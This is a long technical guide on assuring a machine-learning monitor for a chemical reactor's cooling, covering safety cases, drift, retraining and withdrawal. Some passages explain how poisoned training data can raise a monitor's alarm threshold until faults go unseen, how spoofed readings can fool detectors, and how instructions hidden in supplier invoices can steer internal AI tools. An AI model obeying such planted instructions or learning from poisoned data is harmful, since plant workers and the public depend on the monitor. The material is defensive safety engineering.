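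They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved since, but a strong model's first diagnosis was usually wrong in tests on simulated plants, which supports keeping the rule for now.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate. Its worked example, a model that predicts generator failures, lists only the risk that the plant might replace equipment too early, and not the risk that the model could miss a failing generator. An owner should follow the network advice largely as it stands, but will need a proper hazard analysis for the rest.

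### Poisoned training data and false readings

Someone can also attack a learned monitor by corrupting its training data so that the model learns something false, for example that low cooling flow is normal. This is called data poisoning. It can also happen by accident, as it could have if a model had been trained on Texas City's start-up records.

A few bad records in the data used to set an alarm threshold can cause a monitor to miss faults. Suppose a detector's error averages 1.0 on clean data with a standard deviation of 0.2, and engineers set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at 1.6. If 2% of the supposedly normal records come from periods when the cooling was failing and have an error of 5, the mean rises to 1.08 and the standard deviation to 0.59. The threshold rises to about 2.9, and the monitor would miss a fault with an error of 2. Engineers would probably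 find these records if they plotted and inspected the largest errors before setting the threshold.

False readings can make a model produce wrong results while it is running. Tech Jacks Solutions summarises a 2026 advisory from American agencies about intruders who manipulated the data on operators' screens at water, energy and government sites. An anomaly detector may catch one false value that doesn't fit the other readings, but it will report normal operation if an intruder controls all its inputs and makes them resemble those of an ordinary day.

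The best check is an instrument that the intruder can't reach. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. Suppose the reactor's cooling flow falls from 50 to 25 cubic metres an hour while a false reading stays at 50. If the jacket still removes the same heat, the water warms by 10°C instead of 5°C. A heat balance using the false reading would then show 580 kilowatts leaving a reaction that produces 290, clearly an error.

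The same check would miss a smaller change. If the flow fell only to 46, the water would warm by an extra 0.4°C, less than the possible error of 0.6°C in the two temperature sensors. The check would also fail if the temperature readings passed through the same compromised gateway. A dial gauge on the pipe avoids that problem, though someone has to walk to it. A disagreement between two instruments also does not show which one is right.

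Comparing instruments cannot reveal poisoned training data, because every live reading may be correct. The plant should store data from staged cooling faults where neither the supplier nor the monitoring network can change it, and test each new version of the model on that data. This will catch a model that has become worse at detecting those faults, but not one that fails only under conditions the tests leave out. CISA and its partners also recommend continually updating models with new plant data. Updates can correct drift, but each one could let in bad data, so someone should review the new data first.

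### The threat in late 2026

In August 2026, the NSA and four other American agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, which many industrial sites use. Attackers were using AI to write scripts that they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* lists chemicals among the most affected sectors. So far the activity had mainly been reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Installing a monitor adds new traffic, which makes a fake monitoring tool harder to notice. The plant should therefore keep a list of which devices may read from which controllers, and investigate anything else.

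Such an attack could take only minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on a laboratory test in October by the consultancy Booz Allen. The AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios, and got from the edge of a network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. A real plant may have better defences than the laboratory, but a security team that reads its overnight alerts in the morning would be far too late to stop an attack that fast.

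Warnings about real attacks followed within weeks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). By 30 November, CISA had already responded to numerous such incidents in the United States, some at critical infrastructure organisations (CISA (2026), *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*). CISA found that the attackers used familiar methods but worked faster and at greater scale.

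On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI did not name any chemical plants, and the technical signs it lists concern logins, web applications and cloud services, not industrial controllers. Attackers may therefore be most likely to enter a plant with a monitor through the supplier's portal or an old account that the monitor uses to fetch data. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. It also advises requiring human approval before any internal AI tool that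 reads outside material, such as supplier invoices, can change system settings, since attackers can hide instructions in that material.

Because these attacks move so quickly, the FBI wants software to isolate affected systems automatically and let people review the decision afterwards. In a chemical plant with one-way export, security software can cut the reactor's link to the monitor at any time, and the operator loses only the early warning. But if a supplier's service adjusts the feed rate, cutting the connection could leave the reactor running on the last setting it received. The owner should decide in advance which links the software may cut, and test cutting each one while the reactor contains only water. The test should confirm that the monitor's screen changes to "no result" rather than still showing normal operation.

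## Writing the safety case

The reactor's owner now has test results, a reliability estimate, alarm records and network drawings. A safety case combines them into one argument, so a reviewer can see what the plant relies on and where the argument might fail.

### Claims, reasoning and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the trip shuts the feed valve whatever the monitor shows". Evidence is a test result, a drawing or a record, and the reasoning explains why the evidence supports the claim. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model also includes the exceptions that would make a claim false and a statement of how certain the claim is.

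Suppose technicians switch off the monitor ten times and the trip works every time. Those tests support the claim only if the monitor can't interfere with the trip while the monitor is running. A running monitor could interfere by flooding a shared network with messages, and the tests would not detect this.

Writers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has standard boxes for claims, reasoning, evidence and context. Vague words in a claim need definitions. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that an infusion pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which needs definitions of the pump, the use and "adequately safe". The reactor's owner would have to name the model version, the products the reactor makes and the highest acceptable rate of ruptures.

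Hawkins also recommends keeping arguments about risk separate from arguments about confidence. "The trip has its own transmitters" is a claim about risk, while "a qualified technician checked the wiring" is a reason to believe that claim. If a safety case mixes the two, readers can easily lose track of what prevents the accident.

### Two claims that need different proof

Every plant owner who uses a monitor needs to show that it does not weaken the existing safeguards. An owner who also counts the monitor as a layer of protection needs to show that it reduces risk by the amount credited to it.

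The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from drawings, trip tests and records of what staff do. The model's miss rate hardly affects this claim, so even a poor model can pass. The second claim depends on the miss rate, the network, the operators and the time available.

The first claim can be false even if the software has no faults. Suppose staff find the monitor reassuring and so bypass the trip for repairs four more days a year. The trip is then unavailable for an extra 1% of the time. Its PFD with yearly tests was 0.01, so the extra bypassing roughly doubles both the PFD and the expected number of ruptures.

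Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, offers three possible top claims for an AI system: that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other equipment or people will catch them, or that the AI prevents more serious risks than it creates. The first two could show that a monitor does no harm. But Adelard points out that a random number generator could also be harmless if its outputs stayed within safe limits, so the owner still has to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

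### A safety case for the reactor

The owner plans to test the trip only every four years and rely on the monitor to keep ruptures to no more than one in 100,000 years. The monitor has its own transmitters and runs on a server at the site.

The owner should claim no more reliability than the plan needs. If a tenth of the trip's transmitter failures still affect the monitor, a PFD of 0.2 for the monitor and operator together gives 0.0000086 ruptures a year, just inside the target. Fourteen demands without a miss would support a PFD of 0.2 with 95% confidence, compared with 29 for a PFD of 0.1. Analysts usually expect 0.1 from a layer of protection, so the owner would have to justify using 0.2 with a fault tree.

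Claim 1 is that the monitor does not weaken the existing safeguards. Claim 2 is that when cooling is lost, the monitor and operator together stop the feed in time in at least four cases out of five.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 The trip works whatever the monitor does | Wiring drawings, and trip tests with the monitor off, overloaded and showing false readings | They share a transmitter, power supply or network |
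| 1.2 False warnings do not endanger a healthy reactor | A log of each warning and what the operator did | An operator's response upsets the reactor |
| 1.3 Staff do not relax other precautions | Bypass and inspection records from before and after installation | Bypasses increase or inspections slip |
| 2.1 The monitor's sensors register a loss of cooling | Calibrations and staged losses of water flow | One fault misleads the sensors of both the monitor and the trip |
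| 2.2 The model warns in time in every operating mode | Faults staged in each mode, using data its developers have not seen | Nobody has tested a mode, such as start-up |
| 2.3 Operators stop the feed in time | Unannounced drills on every shift | Operators clear warnings without checking them |

The case also assumes that cooling fails no more than once in ten years, that the relief device has a PFD of 0.01, and that the operator gets at least 20 minutes' warning. The last assumption is the weakest, because although falling pressure in the water main may give that much warning, a pump that stops suddenly does not. If a quarter of cooling failures were sudden, the monitor's PFD would be at least 0.25 and claim 2 would be false, however good the model was. An owner who discovers this while writing the case could install a standby pump that starts automatically, which may improve safety more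 than the monitor does.

Even if the two flow meters are separate, one technician might calibrate both on the same day with the same faulty instrument. The reviewer should therefore check who maintains each sensor as well as how it is wired.

Untested operating modes can account for a larger share of failures than of running time. Start-ups after maintenance, for example, might take up 5% of the year but account for 30% of cooling failures. If the monitor shows "no result" during start-up, it misses that 30%, and claim 2 fails. Operators could test the trip before each of these start-ups, while the reactor is stopped. If these start-ups happen every year, the owner gets yearly trip tests with little lost production and may not need credit for the monitor.

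The safety case can address the doubt about operators by stating how often they must respond correctly for claim 2 to hold. If the model catches 95% of failures and the network works 99% of the time, operators must respond correctly to at least about 85% of warnings. The owner should write that limit into the case before the drills begin, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

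### Finding the monitor's own hazards

A HAZOP team normally works through guide words, such as "less" for flow. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), HSE scientist Chambers uses the example of a self-driving vehicle in a factory and adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". A team assessing the reactor could check the sensors, network, model, display and operator in turn for bad outputs such as these.

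| Output | Possible cause | What the operator sees | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The monitor's flow meter sticks low | A warning on a healthy reactor | A second meter, and a safe way to pause the feed |
| Late | Lost readings delay confirmation of the fault | A warning with too little time left | A timed test from sensor to operator |
| Missing | A power cut stops both the pump and the gateway | The last normal result | Backup power, and a "no result" message when data are old |
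| Confidently mistaken | The reactor makes a product the model was not trained on | "Normal", with high confidence | No result for new products, and a separate heat balance |

The situation in the last row is the most dangerous because the operator has no reason to look further. Adelard warns that some AI faults have no visible symptoms, and that nobody should treat a model's confidence score as the probability that it is right.

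Failure-mode analysis should cover the training data as well as the equipment. Chambers ranks the vehicle's failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. An attack on the sensors has the highest severity, 10, but the lowest total, 160, while a failure to choose a route totals 168 with a severity of only 7. Frequency scores for a new model are also mostly guesses. A plant can use the method to find failures, but should examine every potentially fatal one whatever its total.

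Chambers also adapts layer of protection analysis, but a chemical plant should not copy the example unchanged. The example starts with one navigation error every ten years and applies four layers of protection to reach one collision every million years. Two layers are AI systems, with probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of 0.1 and 0.01, and the other two depend on operators. Chemical plants limit counting the same work group twice and claiming a PFD below 0.1. If the same people operate both human layers, applying these limits would give one collision every 10,000 years, ten times the example's target frequency. Even that figure depends on the two AI systems failing independently, which Chambers cautions can't be assumed.

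The slides attribute most of the AI hazards to data and algorithms, but the assessment left out hardware faults. A team studying the reactor has to include them.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Claim 2.2, that the model warns in time, needs the most new evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to produce such evidence while developers build the model. The method, from the University of York, has six stages, each ending with a template for one part of the safety argument.

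| Stage | What the team does | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Warn of failing cooling in time to stop the feed |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Detect a 20% pressure drop within three minutes, even with 1% of readings missing |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Cover every product, phase and season |
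| 4. Learning | Builds and compares models, and records the reasons for each choice | Compare PCA with an autoencoder and explain the threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model independently on unseen data | Stage faults during start-up or with a stuck sensor |
| 6. Deployment | Connects the model, plans for its errors and tests the whole system | Run it beside the existing alarms and cut the gateway's power |

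The team goes back a stage when a test exposes a problem. For example, if the model misses faults in winter, developers may need to collect more winter data or narrow the requirement.

In stage 3, the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is difficult to achieve. For example, a plant with four products, five batch phases, four seasons and six kinds of fault has 480 combinations of conditions, and no owner will stage them all. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps in their data, but expect the team to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

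The team also divides the data into three sets. Developers build the model with the first and test it with the second. They never see the third, which the verification team collects to test the model until it fails. A test set full of difficult faults is good for finding weaknesses, but the owner needs a separate set with a realistic mix of failures to estimate the monitor's PFD.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, which produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. That may be a lot of work for a small chemical company whose monitor only gives advice, though many of the items are records a careful developer would keep anyway.

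AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the plant has given it the right requirements. If an operator needs 20 minutes to respond but the requirement specifies only 10 minutes' warning, the model can pass every stage and still warn too late. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples. Many plant monitors are trained only on data from normal operation, so their developers will have to adapt its advice on labelling and balancing data.

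### A conventional guard around the AI

Adelard explains why good development records are not enough. Engineers have no complete specification to check the model against, and they can't trace a wrong output to one faulty line of code and repair it. Retraining may fix the error but change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so they have to repeat the tests. Even if the model passes tests on two similar inputs, it may fail on an input between them, because its output can change abruptly.

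Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest uses, developers can't currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. The safety case should therefore rest mainly on the surrounding system. This does not rule out the modest claim of 0.2 made for the reactor, but it is a strong reason not to replace the trip with a model.

Adelard proposes surrounding the AI with simpler equipment that limits it. The consultancy calls this equipment a monitor, but "guard" avoids confusion with the reactor's monitor. A guard can check three things:

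- whether the inputs are within the range the AI was designed for,
- whether the AI's internal state suggests trouble,
- whether its output stays within limits known to be safe.

If a check fails, the system moves to a safe state or hands over to a person. Tight limits are easier to justify, but they remove some of the benefit of using AI.

Limiting a model's output with a conventional controller works well when the model acts on the plant. For example, if a model adjusts the reactor's feed rate, the controller can cap the rate at a value that the cooling can always handle. This design is less useful for a model that only gives warnings, because "normal" is an allowed output even when it is wrong. A fixed low-flow rule can raise its own warning, but it catches only faults that the plant could have caught without the model.

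Input checks help more. Ordinary software can show "no result" when the plant is running a product or batch phase on which the model wasn't tested, as it should when a reading is too old. Adelard advises against relying heavily on models trained to detect unfamiliar data, because they depend on the same training data as the monitoring model.

Most of this carries over to chemical plants. The technical problems are the same, and in Britain both industries have to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A plant that often changes products may find the advice on updates harder to follow, because each new product could require retraining and a full set of tests. The nuclear industry also has an established practice of assessing safety software in two ways, by reviewing how well the developers worked and by carrying out independent checks. A chemical company may have to hire someone to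 do the independent checks, and should do so if it wants to claim credit for the monitor in its safety case.

### Whether safety cases make plants safer

In September 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and started a fire that killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had been declared safe in its safety case. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. Very few people at the aircraft's base knew the case existed. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire.

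Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often long, obscure and written to satisfy a rule. Their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson makes a similar criticism, which Hawkins summarises as confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork. A monitor's supplier could easily repeat these mistakes by submitting hundreds of pages of successful tests that include none from a plant start-up.

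Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and involving the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For the reactor, that means asking operators which warnings they ignore and technicians which sensors they distrust.

Hawkins proposes that, after adding each level of the argument, the writer should look for challenges to it, decide how to deal with them and make the changes before continuing. Someone independent then reviews the case. Looking for challenges at each level is better than listing limitations at the end, because the owner can still change the design. For example, the missing standby pump would be found before anyone extended the interval between trip tests.

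There is little evidence that safety cases improve safety in general. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence poor and treat confirmation bias as a credible concern. The main study they cite relied on published literature and interviews. Two of the three helped write AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning, so they had little reason to understate the evidence. They add that most other safety activities also lack proof of effectiveness, and that evidence is scarce partly because companies rarely share safety cases and controlled comparisons are expensive.

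Regulators have taken the criticism seriously. ONR includes the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in its guide for inspectors, and MAA's *MASSC*, the British military's manual on air safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls. But these changes don't show that reviewers now catch more errors. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified infusion pump. The example makes the method easier to follow but doesn't test whether the method reduces bias.

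A company could run its own small test by planting ten errors in a copy of the reactor's safety case, such as a shared power supply or an untested product, and asking independent reviewers to find them. If they find only four, they have probably missed real errors too. With enough reviewers, the company could ask half of them to write down their doubts at each step and see whether that half finds more of the planted errors.

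## Keeping the monitor valid after start-up

A safety case describes the plant as it was during testing. After that, pumps wear, suppliers change and technicians recalibrate meters, so the reactor's monitor can become less reliable even if its software stays the same. The owner has to release the monitor gradually, keep testing it and know when to stop using it.

### Three stages of release

At first the model reads live data and stores results that nobody acts on. Its warnings then go to engineers, and later to the control room as alarms. The existing alarms, inspections and trip tests stay in place throughout.

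| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | Signs that it should move back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | False alarms within the limit, every product and batch phase covered, staged faults caught in time | Not applicable |
| Advice to engineers | A recorded cause for each warning, and successful drills with operators | Engineers stop investigating warnings, or many have no known cause |
| Control-room alarm | The reliability evidence described earlier, if the owner wants to count the monitor as a layer of protection | A missed staged fault, a jump in false alarms, or a change to equipment the model reads |

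Silent running is a good way to measure the false alarm rate. If the limit is one false alarm a month, three months without any would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, provided false alarms occur independently. A single false alarm extends the required period to nearly five months, and changing the threshold restarts the count. A full year is better because cooling water behaves differently in winter.

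Even a year of silent running has only about a 10% chance of including a real loss of cooling, so evidence about misses must come mainly from staged faults. NITE (2022), a Japanese government agency, drafted an evaluation method under which developers report error rates from field trials and the number of cases behind each rate. A trial with no misses is weak evidence if it covered only three pumps. NITE also asks where the training data came from and how developers compensated for rare conditions they could not record.

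An engineer who sees a worrying result during silent running should still call the control room. A shift supervisor should be able to move the monitor back a stage easily and without a meeting.

### Why the plant and the model drift apart

Some drift is slow and reverses suddenly. *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* (2020) describes signs of ageing that build up over times much longer than a batch, then return towards their starting values when staff clean a heat exchanger or replace a catalyst. A model trained only on the months after a cleaning may treat a moderately dirty jacket as abnormal, and one trained only on the months before a cleaning may raise an alarm when the jacket is clean.

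| Cause | What changes in the data | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst ageing | The same feed and temperature give less product and less heat | Plot yield and heat per kilogram of feed under fixed conditions |
| Fouling | The jacket needs colder water or more of it to remove the same heat | Plot the heat removed per degree of temperature difference |
| New feedstock | Several readings change when a new delivery comes into use | Compare the model's scores before and after each delivery |
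| Recalibration | One reading jumps while related readings stay the same | Compare the date and size of the jump with the calibration record |
| Equipment replaced in a shutdown | Relationships between readings change at restart | Repeat the staged tests before using the model's results |

A plant can measure fouling by dividing the heat removed by the average temperature difference between the vessel and the water. If the jacket removes 290 kilowatts at a difference of 40°C, it transfers 7.25 kilowatts per degree. If it later needs a difference of 50°C to remove the same heat, it transfers only 5.8 kilowatts per degree, which is 20% less.

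Changes to neighbouring equipment can matter too. The Liaison Council's checklist warns that removing or modifying it can alter the sunlight and wind that reach the monitored equipment. Maintenance staff can't be expected to know which jobs affect a model, so the work-order system should flag every instrument that supplies data to the model. A job on one of these instruments should stay open until someone has checked the model.

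Engineers often distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Sources don't always apply these terms the same way. ISO/IEC gives a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as an example of data drift, while Myklebust and colleagues list a new camera with a different resolution under concept drift. After either change, the plant has to find out whether the model still detects faults.

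### What a small shift does to the alarms

In the earlier example, a model ran a check every minute and gave a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, or about 1.4 a day. If its scores during normal operation follow a bell curve, the alarm threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 2.09 standard deviations above it, so 1.8% of those scores cross the threshold and cause 26 false alarms a day.

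Operators will complain within a day or two if the mean score rises and causes more false alarms, but they may welcome a fall. If the mean falls by one standard deviation, perhaps because a new flow meter smooths its readings more heavily, false alarms drop to about one a month. But for a fault that raises the score by four standard deviations, the chance of detection at each check also falls, from 82% to 46%. If the alarm needs three detections in a row and the deadline allows only three checks, the chance of a warning in time falls from 55% to 10%, assuming the checks are independent.

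Counting false alarms is therefore a poor way to detect drift. It is better to plot the average score each day, separately for each product, on a control chart. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) calls such charts a long-standing tool for detecting changes in a process. One common kind keeps a running sum:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

where z is how far the day's average lies above its usual value, in standard deviations of the daily average. The chart signals when S passes 5. A drift of one such standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average, so the chart signals after about ten days. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects downward drift. With no drift at all, the two together would give a false signal about once every 15 months if the daily averages were independent and followed a bell curve.

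Other drift detectors track a model's performance, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes. This works for a soft sensor, because the laboratory regularly supplies the correct value. A fault detector on a reactor that loses cooling once in ten years has almost no confirmed faults to be checked against. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) considers detection without labels the most relevant approach for monitoring. It also notes that drift can come from the process, its surroundings or the sensors, so a drift signal may be the first sign of a real fault. If the cooling jacket is fouling, for example, the right response may be to clean it without changing the model.

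### How much models have decayed in tests

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, measured how a monitor's performance decayed over several years. They trained a model on 2015 data to detect cyberattacks on a water-treatment test plant, and set its threshold so that about 0.1% of normal readings would cause a false alarm. On 2017 data the rate was roughly ten times higher, or three to four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors kept causing them.

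The researchers then tried resetting the old model's threshold using 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on 2017 data. Both repairs kept false alarms low on data from 2019, but neither detected attacks well. The evidence on detection is thin because the December 2019 data contain only a few attacks, and results for cyberattacks may not apply to equipment faults such as a failing pump. But the result shows why a plant can't judge a repaired model by its false alarms alone.

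Simple models may last longer. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared soft sensors on a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. When operating conditions seemed to change late in the test period, all the advanced sensors drifted away from the measurements, but a reference sensor with only three inputs kept working well. In a separate comparison, that sensor had the highest average error, at 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110 for the others. Siang and colleagues argue that plant staff would usually prefer a slightly less accurate model that needs less maintenance, and that researchers give too little attention to how long soft sensors last.

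None of these studies measured how a fault detector's miss rate changes over years in a working chemical plant, so an owner has no published figure for how often to retrain the detector. The owner will have to set the interval from the plant's own test results.

### Retraining is a change to the plant

A retrained model should go through management of change like a new valve. The review should ask

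- why the model needs retraining, and whether a plant fault could explain the drift,
- who checked that the new training data are normal,
- whether the inputs, scaling or threshold also changed,
- which inspections, procedures or reliability claims depend on the monitor,
- what operators need to know before the new version starts.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation. For the reactor, a new threshold or a new way of filling gaps in the data should trigger one, even if the model stays the same. A new colour on the display needs only an ordinary software check.

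For the quality level that the reactor's monitor needs, Japan's guideline requires developers to repeat the original tests before each update. They should compare the old and new versions fault by fault, because equal totals can hide a serious loss. Both versions might catch 18 of 20 staged faults, even if the new one misses a stuck cooling valve that the old one caught. Developers should also test the new version on faults staged since the plant changed, and test the whole path from sensor to alarm at least once.

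The new version then runs silently beside the old one, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) proposes, and takes over only after it passes. The plant should keep a complete copy of the old version, including its threshold, its list of inputs and the averages used to scale them, and practise restoring it.

Restoring the old version of the model helps if the new version has a defect, but it may not help if the plant has changed. If a flow meter has been replaced, a model trained on data from the old meter may be wrong for the new meter, and then neither version is fit to use. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives the delay between detecting drift and installing a corrected model as hours to weeks, so the plant needs a way to run without a valid model in the meantime.

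### Models that update themselves

A model that learns continuously from live data has no fixed version to review. ISO/IEC warns that its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. The model can also learn to treat a fault as normal. If fouling reduces the jacket's heat transfer by 0.2% a day, a model that updates every week adjusts to a change of no more than about 1.4% each time, yet after six months the jacket has lost 30% of its capacity.

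*Staying Alive* (2025) compared continuous updating with occasional retraining in a catalytic cracker test case. In two scenarios, a higher pressure drop and a leaking valve, the process changed so much that the error of a model left unchanged was 10 to 100 times higher than in the other scenarios. Continuous updating took less computing time, but occasional retraining was about as accurate, and more accurate for the pressure drop. The changes were sudden and then stayed constant, as they would after most equipment replacements. A fault detector, though, should not adapt to a leaking valve, because the leak is a fault it is meant to detect.

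Continuous learning can also erase what a model learned earlier. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) names this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as a weakness of online methods. After months of updates on winter data, a model may no longer recognise normal summer conditions.

The best argument for letting a monitor update itself is that plant conditions can change faster than staff can retrain it. *TARD* (2025) presents a fault detector that adapts continuously and treats operating parameters separately from sensor measurements. It was more accurate than earlier adaptation methods on data from two real flow facilities. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a more cautious design, which leaves the validated soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction of limited size to its estimate, based on shift logs, maintenance records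 and process signals. When the records are unclear or the signals conflict, the system reduces or removes the correction. Engineers could at least test the soft sensor with the largest allowed correction in each direction.

The Liaison Council does not forbid self-updating, but at its strictest level it requires an automatic quality check before an update takes effect. On a reactor whose failure could kill people, I would run a self-updating model silently to indicate when to retrain, and keep a fixed version for the alarm.

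### Testing the monitor in service

Replaying recorded faults through the model is useful after a software update, but it can't detect drift. An unchanged model will normally produce the same outputs from the same recordings, however much the plant has changed. To test for drift, engineers should add simulated faults to recent normal data. For example, they could take last week's readings, reduce the water flow from 50 to 40 cubic metres an hour and raise the water's temperature rise from 5°C to 6.25°C, which keeps the heat removed the same. They would also have to simulate the controller's response, because a real controller would open the valve.

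Suppose the model caught 95% of such faults when it entered service, and the plant tests it each month on 20 different ones. A good rule would be to withdraw the model if it misses four or more. A model that still catches 95% would fail this test less than 2% of the time, while one that now catches only 70% would fail it about 89% of the time.

These tests should run on a copy of the model so that nobody mistakes a simulated fault for a real one. Once or twice a year, staff should also test the live path by actually changing the water flow while the reactor contains no chemicals. No test signal should reach the trip's inputs.

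The plant also needs a log of how the monitor performed in real events. The log should record misses as well as near-misses, such as a warning that came after the deadline, a correct warning that an operator dismissed, or a fault that a technician noticed first. Each entry needs the time the fault began, the time of any warning and the model version. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) covers how to update failure rates and test intervals from experience, and the owner could do the same for the monitor. ISO/IEC suggests adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. The plant should decide whether to keep each event's recording for testing or use it for retraining.

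### Taking the monitor out of service

In a 2024 presentation on keeping a learned system safe in operation, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Myklebust extended the fallback design in ISO/IEC's technical report, in which a supervisor switches from the AI to a simpler backup. In their version, a separate component checks the AI and reports to a human supervisor, as in the hydrogen adviser described earlier. This component also calculates an index of how far the AI has degraded. Another component retrains and retests the AI offline, under the same human supervisor.

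Separating these jobs prevents the software that detects a problem from also approving its own repair. The presentation describes a concept and gives no results from a plant. NTNU's research proposal *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture* raises the related question of how a simple conventional controller could take over when an AI drifts too far. It notes that researchers have reported few experiments and little real experience in this field.

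A human supervisor may also be too slow for the reactor. If the model becomes invalid at three in the morning, the display should change to "no result" automatically, and a person should decide only when to put the monitor back. Besides the stale readings and untested products or phases already described, it should go out of service when

- the drift chart signals and nobody has yet found the cause,
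- someone has replaced or recalibrated an instrument the model reads and has not rechecked the model,
- the monthly test fails, or the wrong version is running.

The change should trigger a single audible alert in the control room and appear in the shift handover. Otherwise, an operator who is used to the monitor may assume that no alarm means nothing is wrong.

If the owner also tests the trip less often because of the monitor, restoring the old inspection schedule is not enough when the monitor is out of service. A trip last tested three years ago has about a 6% chance of having a hidden fault, and without the monitor the expected rate of ruptures is then six times the owner's target. The owner should test the trip within days or stop the reactor, and write down that time limit before extending the test interval.
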